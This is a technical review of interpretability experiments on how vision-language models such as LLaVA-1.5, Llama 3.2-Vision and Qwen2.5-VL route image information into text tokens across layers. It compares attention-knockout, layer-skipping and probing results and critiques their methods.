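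For "wood or metal?", then, the model appears to use the picture to mark "wood", and the last token picks up the marked word. On ChooseRel, the correct option mattered less. A suggested explanation is that the options come in the middle of the question, so they can't receive information from the words that follow.

This limits how far the result extends to other short questions. For example, "What is the color of the shirt that the man is wearing?" contains no answer options for the model to mark. Of the six question types, only CompareAttr and QueryAttr lack such options, and QueryAttr is the only type where the last token took a little information directly from the image. Because CompareAttr did not show this effect, the missing options cannot fully explain it.

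### How firm the two LLaVA stages are

The early drop of 60% is surprisingly large, because the window covered at most nine of the 40 layers and the question tokens could still attend to the image in all the others. The drop is roughly what we would expect if the model had no access to the image at all. Four of the six question types have only two possible answers, so a model guessing evenly would give the right answer a probability of about 0.5, a drop of about 50% if it had been nearly certain before. The drop from guessing would be somewhat larger for CompareAttr and QueryAttr, which have a few more plausible answers.

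One explanation is that later reading of the image depends on the earlier reading. Another is that the block disrupts more than the flow of visual information. The questions average only about 11 tokens, so a few text tokens take over all the attention weight that the image loses. As a result, each question token may enter the next layers with a vector unlike any from training. Replacing the image values with an average over many pictures, without changing the attention weights, would help distinguish the two explanations.

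The evidence for the object stage around layer 10 is stronger. Patches outside the boxes usually outnumber those inside, so a larger effect from blocking them could be partly due to their number. Around layer 10, blocking the patches inside the boxes had the larger effect, which the difference in number can't explain.

The size of both drops also depends on the window's width. On ChooseAttr, the team tried widths of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 15 layers. Both drops appeared at the narrower widths, and wider windows made them larger and gradually merged them into one. The figures of 60% and 21% therefore apply only to nine-layer windows.

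*What's in the Image?* (Kaduri et al.) conflicts with parts of this account. It found that roughly the middle quarter of the layers carries most of the flow between image and text, and that early layers contribute only marginally. Differences between models may explain some of the disagreement, since Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller early drop in LLaVA-1.5-7B than in the 13B model.

Findings about the route also conflict. Neo et al. (2025), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found that the model extracts information about objects from the image tokens at the last token position, a path that barely mattered in the GQA experiments. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used causal patching on synthetic and natural images and found that models rely on two distinct pathways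 to solve visual tasks. The route through the question tokens is well supported for GQA-style questions, but concatenation models may also use other routes.

### The Llama 3.2-Vision experiments

Saporita and colleagues used three benchmarks, which contain open-ended questions about natural images (VQAv2), multiple-choice questions about natural images (Visual7W) and questions about documents (DocVQA). The benchmark names and the model's size, 11B, come from AImageLab's *MLLMs-FlowTracker*, the code that accompanies the paper.

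The code masks one of four attention paths at a time: from the last token to itself, from the question to the last token, from the image to the question, and from the image to the last token. It masks the two text paths in the self-attention layers and the two image paths in the cross-attention layers.

From the effects of these masks, Saporita and colleagues describe four stages:

1. The model interprets the question.
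2. Visual information enters the text representation, in early to middle layers.
3. The model reasons about the task, using the combined representation.
4. It predicts the answer.

The architecture makes part of the opening stage unavoidable, because the question passes through three frozen self-attention layers before any text token can attend to the image. Those layers process the question as the text-only model would.

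### Why fusion comes later on documents

Saporita and colleagues found that, on documents, the model fuses image and text only after it has processed the meaning of the question. They link the delay to the complexity of the task, and the way cross-attention works suggests a more specific reason. The general content of a bedroom photograph (a bed, a door, daylight) helps with almost any question about it. A scanned invoice holds hundreds of words, and nearly all of them are irrelevant to "What is the due date?" To find the right patches, a text token needs a query vector that already represents something like "the date by which the customer must pay". The word "date" alone would match every date on the page, including the invoice date. The model needs several self-attention layers, in which "date" can attend to "due", to build the more specific query.

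A cross-attention model also loses less than one might expect by taking in image information late, because later layers can still attend to the unchanged image tokens. However, fewer self-attention layers then remain to process that information.

The early cross-attention layers presumably still add something to the text tokens on documents, because their gates are fixed numbers that apply the same scaling to documents as to photographs. "Postpones" here refers to the knockout result, which means that the answer depends less on what those layers add. Later layers might also make up for a blocked early layer more easily on documents, which would give the same knockout result.

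The benchmarks differ in both pictures and questions, so the delay could come from either. Asking two kinds of question about the same scan would separate these causes. If the delay comes from finding the right words on the page, fusion should be early for "Is this a letter or a form?" and late for "What is the due date?" If the picture causes the delay, fusion should be late for both.

### The two accounts side by side

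| Step | Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-13B | Saporita and colleagues, Llama 3.2-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | No separate stage; the question tokens already depend on the image in the first layers | A stage of its own, before fusion |
| Image into question tokens | Two stages: the whole scene at about layers 0–4, the relevant objects around layer 10 | One stage in early to middle layers, later on documents |
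| Work on the task | Not a named stage, but question text flows into the answer options before the last token reads them | A stage of its own, after fusion |
| Answer | The last token reads the question tokens in middle layers; the answer appears in lowercase, then capitalised | Final stage |

In both accounts, visual information enters the text before the model forms its answer. Neither design requires this order, because in both the last token can also read the image directly.

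The agreement may come more from the language models than from how the image enters. Zhang and colleagues also gave Vicuna-13B, the text-only model inside LLaVA-1.5-13B, written descriptions of the pictures instead of the pictures. The last token again took information from the question in the middle layers. Text models therefore already have this second step, and LLaVA's fine-tuning seems to have preserved it. Llama 3.2-Vision's language layers were frozen, so they could hardly have lost it. Vicuna's last token also took information directly from the descriptions, in the lower layers, whereas LLaVA's took almost none directly from the image.

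The difference in the number of fusion stages is less clear than it appears in the table. In the LLaVA-NeXT version built on Llama 3 8B, blocking the whole image from the question also produced a single drop. The two stages appeared only when the team blocked object patches and the remaining patches separately. That model concatenates image and text tokens, and its language model is closely related to the one in Llama 3.2-Vision. The four paths in AImageLab's code treat the image as a whole, so the code could have missed a similar pair of stages in Llama 3.2-Vision. The obvious next experiment would be to repeat the patch comparison on Llama 3.2-Vision.

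The width of the window also matters. If the group used nine-layer windows, most of those in the early layers would have covered two cross-attention layers at once and blurred any boundary between them. *FG-TRACER* (Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues, 2026) later used nine-layer windows when it ran one procedure on both designs. In LLaVA, but not in Llama, blocking the image also shifts attention weight onto text. If that shift causes part of LLaVA's early drop, Llama would not show a matching drop even if it used the image in the same way.

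The experiments also do not show that fusion depends on the task in only one of the two designs. Zhang and colleagues found that the same layers were involved in all six question types, but all six concern everyday photographs. They got similar results on two benchmarks that require outside knowledge, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, but they did not test documents, so LLaVA might also postpone fusion on an invoice.

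### Other differences between the studies

The two studies differ in much more than model design. The models have different vision encoders, different numbers of image tokens, and language layers that differ in size and training. The studies also use different questions and question formats. Any of these could explain a difference between the results, so a similarity is more convincing, subject to the reservation about language models above.

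Even the last step, in which the answer takes its final form, varies among concatenation models. The Llama 3 version of LLaVA-NEXT never showed the lowercase answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this model first produces a line break, which cues a capital letter. The two-step answer in LLaVA-1.5 therefore seems to come from Vicuna rather than from concatenation.

Both groups also analysed only questions that the model answered correctly. This avoids the difficulty of interpreting a drop in the probability of a wrong answer, but it favours easy cases. In document reading, where models often fail, the correctly answered questions may be those with large print or an obvious place to look. Neither result shows whether a wrong answer comes from failed fusion or from faulty reasoning after successful fusion.

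A fall in probability when a path is blocked shows that the answer depended on that path, but not what information the path carried. Suppose that stopping the token "shirt" from attending to the image halves the probability of "Yellow". The token may have been collecting the shirt's colour, or only the man's position, which later layers needed to find the colour. Blocking object patches and other patches separately narrows this down by showing where in the image the information came from. Activation patching with a yellow and a blue version of the same shirt would test whether the token had received the colour itself.

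## One blocking test on three models: reading text, captions and chart reasoning

*FG-TRACER* (Saporita and colleagues, WACV, March 2026) applies the same blocking procedure and benchmarks to three models. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B concatenate image and text tokens, while Llama 3.2-11B-Vision uses cross-attention. The tests cover captions and chains of reasoning, not only one-word answers.

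Including Qwen makes the comparison much more useful. An abstract by Saporita and colleagues on the conference's website names only LLaVA and Llama. With only those two, it would be impossible to tell whether a difference in results came from the design or from something else that differs between the models.

### Models, questions and blocked paths

TextVQA contains questions about writing in photographs, which need only short answers. For COCO 2014, a collection of everyday photographs, the models wrote captions. For ChartQA, which contains questions about charts, the team prompted the models to reason step by step before giving a final answer. These responses average 125 tokens.

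The main analysis includes only items that the model answered correctly. That left about 2,000 TextVQA questions per model, and the team drew 2,000 COCO items at random from those answered correctly. For ChartQA, the analysis used 2,000 items each for Llama and Qwen but only 400 for LLaVA, which were all the questions it got right. Those 400 are probably the easier ones, so a difference between LLaVA and the other models on charts may be partly due to the questions used.

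The procedure blocks the same four paths as the earlier study of Llama, one at a time, but all the text before the last token takes the place of the question. The last token changes at every step of a long answer. When the model has just written "The chart shows", the last token is "shows", which becomes part of the earlier text one step later. Image-to-last flow therefore means that information moves directly from the image to the newest token while the model predicts the next one.

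Each block covers nine consecutive layers, which is a different share of each model's layers. *Cross-modal Information Flow* by Zhang and colleagues used the same width on LLaVA, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B has only 28 language layers, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). The counts below apply except near the first and last layers.

| Model | Language-model layers | Share covered by nine layers | Layers where text can read the image | Of these, blocked by one window |
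|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 22.5% | 40 | 9 (22.5%) |
| Llama 3.2-11B-Vision | 40 | 22.5% | 8 | 1 or 2 (12.5% or 25%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 32% | 28 | 9 (32%) |

A larger drop in Qwen than in LLaVA may therefore mean only that the block removed more of the model. The order and position of the drops are easier to compare than their size.

### A measure for long answers

For a one-token answer, it is enough to compare the token's probability before and after blocking. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes accumulate. Saporita and colleagues give the example of a 125-token answer in which blocking lowers every token's probability by 5%. The probability of the whole answer then falls by 99.84% (0.95¹²⁵ ≈ 0.0016), so almost any block would appear to destroy a long answer.

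They correct for this by taking the L-th root, where L is the number of tokens. If p is the product of the token probabilities without blocking and p̂ the product with blocking, the change is

Δ = (p̂^(1/L) − p^(1/L)) / p^(1/L) × 100

The L-th root of the product is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In the example, Δ is −5%, which matches the change in each token's probability. For a one-token answer, L is 1 and the formula is the same as the one Zhang and colleagues used.

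The team checked the effect of the root on Llama's results. Without it, the curves for TextVQA and for ChartQA's final answers keep their shape because those answers are short, but the curves for captions and full reasoning chains lose their patterns.

The root corrects for length when blocking affects all tokens about equally, but the result is harder to interpret when the damage falls on a few words. Suppose a 20-token caption contains two tokens that only the picture can supply, and blocking cuts the probability of each by 90% and leaves the other 18 unchanged. Then Δ is about −21%, whereas the same 90% cut in a one-token answer gives −90%. Δ therefore depends on both how many words rely on the image and how strongly they do.

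Image-to-text flow was stronger on TextVQA than on the other datasets, which Saporita and colleagues attribute to the fine detail needed to read text. That is plausible, but captions and reasoning chains also contain many words like "of" and "the", which pull their averages towards zero.

### When the image enters the text

In all three models, stopping the earlier text from attending to the image does the most damage in early to middle layers. The models differ in when image information starts to enter the text and in whether this happens once or twice.

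- In LLaVA, fusion begins in the earliest layers and has two stages, as Zhang and colleagues had found on GQA.
- In Llama, fusion has a single stage that begins in the first cross-attention layers.
- In Qwen, fusion also has a single stage, but it does not begin until the middle layers.

With a nine-layer window, the test can only roughly locate where image information starts to flow in Llama. A window centred on layer 0 covers layers 0 to 4, so it blocks the cross-attention layer at position 3, even though no text token can attend to the image in layers 0 to 2. A window centred anywhere from layer 4 to layer 7 blocks the cross-attention layers at positions 3 and 8 together.

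The width of the window does not explain Qwen's delay. Each window extends four layers ahead of its centre, so the curve drops before the centre reaches the layers responsible. The width can therefore only make Qwen's fusion appear to start earlier than it does.

The delay may occur because Qwen's image tokens exchange information among themselves before the text takes information from them. Llama's fixed image tokens cannot do this. LLaVA's can, but its text takes information from the image immediately. Blocking attention among Qwen's image tokens would test the explanation, but this attention is not one of the four paths.

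In all three models, the flow from the earlier text to the last token also has two stages. Saporita and colleagues interpret the early stage as the model working out what the prompt means. The later stage comes after most of the fusion, and they think the model then uses the combined information to find the answer. Zhang and colleagues saw this flow mainly in the middle layers of the same LLaVA model, but they blocked only the question. FG-TRACER blocks all preceding text, which may explain the extra early stage.

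Blocking the last token's attention to itself has a strong effect in Qwen's earliest layers but almost none in LLaVA and Llama. Saporita and colleagues conclude that Qwen's last token first takes in information from itself. However, the residual stream keeps the token's own vector whether or not the token attends to itself. The block also moves attention weight to other tokens, and that shift could cause the effect.

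### Reading text and writing captions

On TextVQA, information flows noticeably from the image directly to the last token after fusion. This qualifies the earlier result for LLaVA, because the same 13B model's last token received almost no information directly from the image on GQA. The two measures are nearly the same for short answers, so the difference probably comes from the questions. In many GQA questions, the model only has to use the image to choose between two options already in the text. A name on a shop sign doesn't appear in the question, and the model may need several tokens to spell it. It could plausibly do this by reading the sign again for each token.

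Captioning needs direct reading for a similar reason. The instruction to describe a picture gives no hint of which objects matter, so the model has to choose as it writes. All three models show substantial image-to-last flow after fusion. This flow stays steady through the layers in which Llama and Qwen form their answers, but it fades in LLaVA's last layers. Saporita and colleagues suggest that LLaVA has taken in all it needs by then. The curves plot flow by layer rather than by position in the caption, so they do not show whether LLaVA relies less on the picture towards the end of a sentence.

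Llama's steady late flow is partly expected from its layout, because only one self-attention layer comes after the last cross-attention layer to carry visual information from earlier words to the last token.

Qwen has no such constraint, since it can read the image in every layer, yet its direct flow in the final layers is stronger than in the other models on all datasets. The window may exaggerate this a little, because when centred on the final layer it covers the last five layers, which are 18% of Qwen's layers but 12.5% of LLaVA's. Song, Li and Yu (2026) provide some independent support for late reading in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*. They masked individual layers and found that the model attends to the image again at a deep layer, just before it produces its output.

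### Chart reasoning

One ChartQA item in the supplement by Saporita and colleagues asks for the difference between a chart's values for high blood sugar and high blood pressure. Llama wrote down 879 and 676, subtracted one from the other, and ended with "FINAL ANSWER: 203". For such responses, the team measured information flow over the whole response. They also gave the model its own finished chain of reasoning as input and measured the flow for only the final answer.

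Text-to-last flow is strong in all three models over the whole response, as expected, because most words in an English paragraph depend on the words before them. Image-to-text flow is stronger in LLaVA than in the other two. Saporita and colleagues say this may reflect LLaVA's weaker reasoning on charts.

When the model already has the reasoning chain, image-to-text flow falls sharply in all three models. It is minimal in Llama and Qwen, and a little remains in LLaVA. The final answer therefore comes mostly from the written chain in both designs. The chain's words can still attend to the image while the model reprocesses them, but the small drop from blocking suggests that the model needs only the words themselves.

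In the blood pressure example, the chain already contains the number 203, and the model only has to copy it. Three of the four sample responses in the supplement state the answer in this way. In the fourth, the chain compares a median of 40% with 45%, and the model has to answer "No". The result shows that the models use their written conclusions, but it provides little evidence about whether the earlier steps influenced those conclusions.

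Llama's minimal flow is also weaker evidence than Qwen's, because each window leaves at least six of Llama's eight cross-attention layers open. A simple way to settle the matter would be to keep the chain, remove the image and measure how often the final answer changes.

### Which words depend on the image

To find out which words depend on the image, Saporita and colleagues used the same formula to measure the drop for single words when they blocked image-to-text flow. The table gives the two largest and two smallest drops among frequent words for each model.

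| | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, largest | first −66%, corresponding −62% | examine −77%, look −70% | examine −62%, following −39% |
| ChartQA, smallest | need −2%, a −3% | need −3%, of −3% | the −3%, of −4% |
| COCO, largest | that −82%, another −70% | showcasing −79%, setting −79% | while −66%, setting −65% |
| COCO, smallest | food −1%, of −2% | image −0.3%, of −4% | image −0.6%, by −3% |

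Grammatical words and stock phrases hardly depend on the image in any of the three models. The word "image" itself depends little on the picture because Llama and Qwen often open a caption with "The image depicts", whatever the picture shows. The paper describes the words with large drops as expressing spatial, temporal, procedural or contextual relations.

That description is open to doubt, because the analysis kept only words more frequent than 90% of the vocabulary in the responses. This filter will rarely keep a particular number from a chart, such as 879, or a word like "toucan", which appears in one of Llama's sample captions. One would expect such words to depend most on the picture, but the table can't show whether they do.

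Some of the large drops may also have little to do with visual content. A model can begin a chain with "examine the chart", "look at the chart" or many other phrases, and the image has little effect on which one it uses. A word with many substitutes may lose probability whenever something disturbs the model. Replacing the image with a different chart, instead of blocking it, would help to show whether a drop depends on the chart's content. If "examine" kept its probability, the word would depend on there being a chart but not on what the chart contains.

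### Other window widths and wrong answers

The supplement repeats the test with windows of 3, 5, 7, 11 and 15 layers, but only for Llama on TextVQA and COCO. Saporita and colleagues found the same patterns at every width, with larger drops for wider windows. They prefer nine layers as a compromise, arguing that narrow windows show mainly local effects and wide ones suppress too much.

Narrow windows have an advantage for Llama. Away from the ends of the stack, a five-layer window always contains exactly one cross-attention layer, so it tests each of them separately, while a fifteen-layer window always contains three. A three-layer window contains one or none, and where it contains none, blocking the image paths should cause no drop.

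The patterns were the same with a five-layer window, so the nine-layer window probably did not merge two stages of fusion in Llama into one. But FG-TRACER blocks the whole image at once, so, like the earlier Llama study, it could still have missed two stages that involve different patches.

The window width matters most for Qwen, but the supplement does not include this test for it. A seven-layer window would cover 25% of Qwen's layers, close to the 22.5% that nine layers cover in the other models.

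The supplement also examines TextVQA questions that the models answered wrongly, and finds the same patterns in all three. Saporita and colleagues conclude that failures do not come from a breakdown in fusion. The result supports a narrower claim, that wrong answers depend on the same paths and layers as right ones. If a sign reads "Bakery" and the model answers "Battery", the visual information may have travelled by the usual route but arrived with some letters wrong. Blocking would still give the usual curves.

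### The differences do not follow the design

Three of the differences between the models set LLaVA apart, and Llama and Qwen behave alike.

| Result | LLaVA (concatenation) | Llama (cross-attention) | Qwen (concatenation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of fusion | Two | One | One |
| Start of fusion | Earliest layers | First cross-attention layers | Middle layers |
| Last token attending to itself | Negligible | Negligible | Strong in the earliest layers |
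| Direct reading in late layers, captions | Fades | Steady | Steady |
| Image-to-text flow with the chain supplied | Some | Minimal | Minimal |

In all five rows, LLaVA and Qwen either differ from each other or both match Llama. If the way the image enters the model caused these differences, LLaVA and Qwen should agree with each other and differ from Llama. For instance, concatenation alone cannot explain two stages of fusion, since Qwen concatenates and has one stage.

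Llama and Qwen may resemble each other because both are newer than LLaVA-1.5 and better at reading text and charts. *Counting Circuits* (2026), which used activation patching to trace how models count objects, gives some support for this from another task. Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL-3.5, which all concatenate image and text tokens, shared one routing pattern, while LLaVA-1.5 did not pass the count to the final token of the prompt. The paper hypothesizes that training left this mechanism underdeveloped in LLaVA.

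FG-TRACER cannot separate these explanations, because the models also differ in their encoders, language models and training data. It includes only one cross-attention model, Llama. Even if Llama had behaved differently from the other two, the cause could have been its frozen language layers or the wide spacing of its cross-attention layers, and a cross-attention model need not have either feature.

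## Removing whole layers and reading the internal representations

In Qwen2.5-VL, the text tokens read the image late, possibly because the image tokens first exchange information among themselves. *FG-TRACER* could not test this explanation, but Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) used an additional intervention that can, in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*. They studied six models that concatenate image and text tokens: LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 with 4 and 8 billion, InternVL2-8B and Cambrian-8B. (Cambrian also uses cross-attention, but only to compress the image before its tokens join the sequence.) They also ran a related test on Llama 3.2-Vision-90B.

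### Skipping layers and blocking attention

Their attention knockout prevents every text token from attending to any image token in a range of layers, but those layers still update the image tokens as usual. Layer skipping blocks the same attention and also leaves the image tokens unchanged. If the image tokens skip layers 0 to 5, layer 6 receives them as the projector produced them, along with text tokens that have passed through all six layers without access to the image.

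Comparing the two interventions distinguishes layers where the text tokens take in image information from layers where the model processes the image tokens for later use. If knockout in a range of layers does no harm but skipping the range does, the text tokens did not need information from the image there, but the model was changing the image tokens in a way that mattered later.

In Llama 3.2-Vision the image tokens have no updates to skip, so layer skipping reduces to knockout.

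Palacios and colleagues averaged the scores on six benchmarks, with 2,000 questions from each, and rescaled the average so that 1 is the intact model's score and 0 is the score of the same model with the image removed from all layers. For example, if a model scores 60 with the image and 40 without it, an intervention that lowers its score to 58 gives a rescaled score of 0.9.

In LLaVA-7B, OneVision-4B and InternVL2-8B, removing the image from the first six layers left this figure above 0.9. Removing it from about the first half of the layers reduced performance to chance. Removing it from a sliding window of five layers reduced performance most around layer 8 in LLaVA-7B, layer 16 in OneVision-4B and layer 12 in InternVL2-8B. Windows at the very beginning or end had little effect. The other three models showed the same broad pattern.

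In LLaVA, the curves for the two interventions nearly coincide, so the model changes the image tokens and reads them in the same layers. OneVision-4B has a separate preparation stage between layers 6 and 12, where knockout did no harm but skipping did a lot. Such a stage could explain late fusion in Qwen2.5-VL, which is from the same family as OneVision's language model, Qwen3. But skipping may do some of its damage by giving a later layer image vectors of a kind that layer never received in training.

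The lack of harm from intervening on the early layers is hard to reconcile with the 60% drop that Zhang and colleagues found for early layers in LLaVA-1.5-13B. Window width can't explain the difference, since their window centred on layer 0 also covered five layers. The measure might explain it, because Zhang and colleagues recorded the probability of the answer, which can fall from 0.9 to 0.36 without changing the answer if the rest of the probability is spread over many other words. Kaduri et al. also found that early layers contribute only marginally, so two studies suggest that LLaVA can do without reading the image in its early layers, even if it normally makes some use of it.

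Text behaves differently. When Palacios and colleagues skipped just a few early layers for prompts without images, scores on language benchmarks fell almost to chance. They connect this with earlier work on text models, which found that the first layers assemble pieces of words into whole words and phrases, a step image tokens don't need.

### What the last token represents

To find out what the middle layers produce, Palacios and colleagues asked the models to classify pictures from seven datasets, with ten options per question, and changed which letter stood for which class between questions. A picture of a dog might come with "A: dog, B: cat" in one prompt and "A: cat, B: dog" in another. For each prompt, they took the last token's vector at a given layer, found the 30 prompts with the closest vectors, and counted how many had a picture of the same class.

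This share peaked at 0.9, in layer 12 for LLaVA-7B, layer 20 for OneVision-4B and layer 16 for InternVL2-8B. In those layers, the vectors for dogs are grouped together, whichever answer letter is correct. In later layers the share fell below 0.4 because the vectors regrouped by answer letter. The peaks come a few layers after those where removing the image did the most damage, as one would expect if the model takes in the image first and then identifies what it shows.

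In a related test on multiple-choice benchmarks, a simple classifier trained on the last token's vector matched the full model's accuracy by about layer 14 in LLaVA-7B, 20 in OneVision-4B and 16 in InternVL2-8B. The logit lens reached that accuracy only in later layers. The information may therefore be present before the layer at which a word first appears under the lens.

### Training only the middle layers

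If the middle layers contribute most to performance, training only those layers should work nearly as well as training all of them. Palacios and colleagues repeated the second stage of LLaVA-7B's training but updated only the projector and layers 6 to 16 of the language model. This model reached 98.9% of the fully trained model's average score. Updating the other 21 layers instead gave 93.7%. For OneVision-4B, updating layers 8 to 25 gave 100.4%, and updating the other 18 layers gave 98.0%.

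Training the middle layers worked better, but the alternatives still came within 2 to 6% of full training, even though their middle language-model layers were not trained on images in the second stage. A text model's middle layers can therefore handle visual information that arrives in a suitable form. Llama 3.2-Vision depends on this ability because its language layers are frozen.

Training the middle layers helped most on benchmarks that depend on the picture. Palacios and colleagues measured this dependence as

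image reliance = (score with image − score without image) / score with image

For OneVision-8B, image reliance (the fraction of the score lost when the image is removed) is 0.89 on CountBench, which asks how many objects are in a picture, and 0.19 on MMMU, a set of exam questions. The model scores 85.5 with the image and 9.4 without it on CountBench, and 55.6 and 45.1 on MMMU. Averaged over four models, image reliance had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the advantage of training the middle layers.

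### Switching off cross-attention layers in the 90B model

The team changed no weights in Llama 3.2-Vision-90B. They left the cross-attention layers on in one range of depths and switched off the rest, then did the reverse. The ranges are numbered across all 100 layers, so layers 15 to 65 include ten cross-attention layers (18 to 63) and exclude the other ten (3, 8, 13 and 68 to 98). Starting the range at layer 10 also includes layer 13, which makes the split eleven to nine.

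The scores below are percentages of the intact model's score.

| Cross-attention layers left on | Number | Multiple choice | Open-ended | CV-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15–65 | 10 | 104.1 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Outside 15–65 | 10 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 44.6 |
| Within 10–65 | 11 | 108.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 103.5 |
| Outside 10–65 | 9 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 39.5 |

The 15–65 comparison is persuasive because the split is equal. Each half has ten layers to read the same image tokens, yet one half does nearly everything that all twenty layers do.

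The two averages cover different tests, however, because results on the English and Chinese versions of MMBench are missing for the layers outside 15–65. The 44.6% figure averages five benchmarks, and the 99.8% figure averages seven. The missing results also account for part of the difference between 44.6% and 39.5%, and that difference is weak evidence about the value of layer 13.

The percentages also use a different scale from those for the concatenation models. Here 0 means a score of zero, and Palacios and colleagues give no score for the 90B model without an image. As a rough substitute, their other models keep between 51% and 60% of their full scores without an image on the two open-ended benchmarks, GQA and VQAv2 (calculated from the published scores). The outer cross-attention layers of the 90B model kept 45% to 48%. If 0 meant the score without an image, these layers would probably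 be near 0 or below it, and the advantage of the inner layers would look even larger.

The intact 90B model's own scores are a bigger worry. It scored 0.0 on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, where LLaVA-7B scored 82.0. On ChartQA it scored 25.7, against 87.4 for the much smaller OneVision-4B. A model that can use images at all should not score zero on POPE, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise its answers. The layer test doesn't include POPE or ChartQA, but it does include GQA and VQAv2, and on both the 90B model scored below all the others, including LLaVA-7B. It scored highest of all on SEED-Bench, which asks multiple-choice questions.

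If the model lost points for wording or format, switching off layers could change its score by changing how it phrases answers, without affecting what it extracts from the image. The multiple-choice score of 108.5% with nine layers off may reflect this. Formatting alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 99.8% against 44.6%, but differences of a few points in the table mean little.

Palacios and colleagues also found that the inner layers' advantage in the 90B model is larger on benchmarks that rely more on the image. This is nearly guaranteed, because removing layers that read the image can't lower the score much on a benchmark the model can answer without the image.

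### Early fusion in the 11B model

The 90B model lost almost nothing without layers 3, 8 and 13, which seems to conflict with *FG-TRACER*, where fusion in the 11B model begins at the first cross-attention layers.

Comparing layers by relative depth resolves part of the conflict. Layers 15 to 65 out of 100 correspond to roughly layers 6 to 26 out of 40. In the 11B model, that range includes cross-attention layers 8, 13, 18 and 23, so layer 3 is the only early one outside it. *FG-TRACER*'s nine-layer windows often blocked layers 3 and 8 together, so much of the early effect may come from layer 8.

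The experiments also measure different effects. *FG-TRACER* measures how far the answer's probability falls when a few reading layers are blocked. Palacios and colleagues measure whether the model still answers correctly when only some reading layers remain. An early layer can contribute in normal use and still be replaceable by a later one that reads the same image tokens. The 90B model may also have more redundant reading layers, since it has 20 and the 11B model has eight.

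The outer set combines three early layers with seven late ones. Its poor score shows that the early and late layers together aren't enough, but not what the early layers could do with the middle ones. The matching experiment on the 11B model would keep only layers 8, 13, 18 and 23 in one run, and only layers 3, 28, 33 and 38 in another. If fusion depends on layer 3, the first run should fail.

### Information imbalance

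Palacios and colleagues also asked whether a picture and a caption of it lead to the same internal state. They gave each model two versions of each question, one with the picture and one with a caption in its place, and recorded the last token's vector at every layer. Human annotators wrote the captions for VQAv2 and COCO-QA, and Qwen3-VL generated them for the other datasets.

One could compare the two vectors directly, but image and text states may occupy different regions of the space even when they encode the same facts. Information imbalance compares neighbourhoods instead. For each of N prompts, one finds the nearest other prompt among the image versions, and then looks up how near that same prompt is among the caption versions (1 for the nearest, 2 for the next, and so on). With rᵢ for this rank,

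Δ(image → text) = (2 / N²) · Σᵢ rᵢ

If the two arrangements are unrelated, the average rank is N/2 and Δ is about 1. If every prompt has the same nearest neighbour in both arrangements, every rank is 1 and Δ is 2/N, which is close to 0 for thousands of prompts.

Suppose we have captioned pictures of a dog, a cat, a wolf and a lion. In the caption representations, the dog and the cat are closest to each other, the wolf's nearest neighbour is the dog, the lion's is the cat, and the wolf and the lion are farthest apart. In the image representations, the dog and the cat are again closest, but the wolf and the lion are now each other's nearest neighbours, perhaps because both stand in dry grass. The wolf's second-nearest neighbour is the dog, and the lion's is the cat.

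| Prompt | Nearest in images | Its rank in captions | Nearest in captions | Its rank in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Cat | 1 | Cat | 1 |
| Cat | Dog | 1 | Dog | 1 |
| Wolf | Lion | 3 | Dog | 2 |
| Lion | Wolf | 3 | Cat | 2 |
| Sum | | 8 | | 6 |

Δ(image → text) = 2/16 × 8 = 1.0 and Δ(text → image) = 2/16 × 6 = 0.75. The second value is lower, so the captions predict the arrangement of the images better than the images predict the arrangement of the captions. With only four prompts, even perfect agreement would give 0.5. Palacios and colleagues used up to 3,000 prompts per dataset, which lowers the minimum to below 0.001. Ordinary similarity scores would give the same number in both directions, so they would not show this difference.

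For the concatenation models, the comparison paired every layer of the image run with every layer of the caption run, before and after the second stage of training. That stage lowered the imbalance in both directions, mostly in the middle layers (6 to 13 in LLaVA-7B, about 16 to 22 in OneVision-4B, and 8 to 13 in InternVL2-8B). In later layers, the caption representations stayed somewhat more informative than the image representations.

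Llama 3.2-Vision-90B has a similar region of low imbalance in both directions in its early to middle layers. Meta never updated the language layers on images, so this alignment can't come from changes to the language model. The cross-attention layers must add updates that move the text positions into states the language model already reaches from captions.

That inference needs a control that the 90B test lacks. Both versions of a prompt contain the same question, so "What colour is the bus?" will lie near other colour questions in both arrangements, whatever the picture adds. Comparing LLaVA before and after training helps separate the question's effect from the picture's, because the questions stay the same while the alignment changes. The 90B results cover only the finished model. Pairing each picture with a different picture's caption, while keeping the question, would measure how much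 of the alignment comes from the question alone.

### Where LLaVA keeps an object

The experiments so far concern the text positions, above all the last token. Neo et al. examined the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, first testing whether a token holds information about its own part of the picture. They replaced chosen image tokens, as they left the projector, with the average of all image tokens from 50,000 photographs, and counted how often the model stopped recognising an object it had recognised before. They used 4,318 pictures with a small object and three tests: describing the picture, answering yes or no to whether the object is there, and, on 100 hand-picked pictures, answering questions such as "What is on the bed?"

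| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description fails | Yes/no fails | Question fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches containing the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The same plus adjacent patches | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Tokens with the highest attribution scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Tokens with unusually large vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

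An object's information is therefore mostly in the matching patches, with some in their neighbours. The attribution scores in the third row estimate each token's influence on a "yes" answer. Ablating tokens selected by location did more damage than ablating a larger number selected by influence. Neo et al. kept only pictures in which the model failed once noise covered the object, which excludes cases where context reveals the answer. The failure rates would therefore be lower in ordinary photographs.

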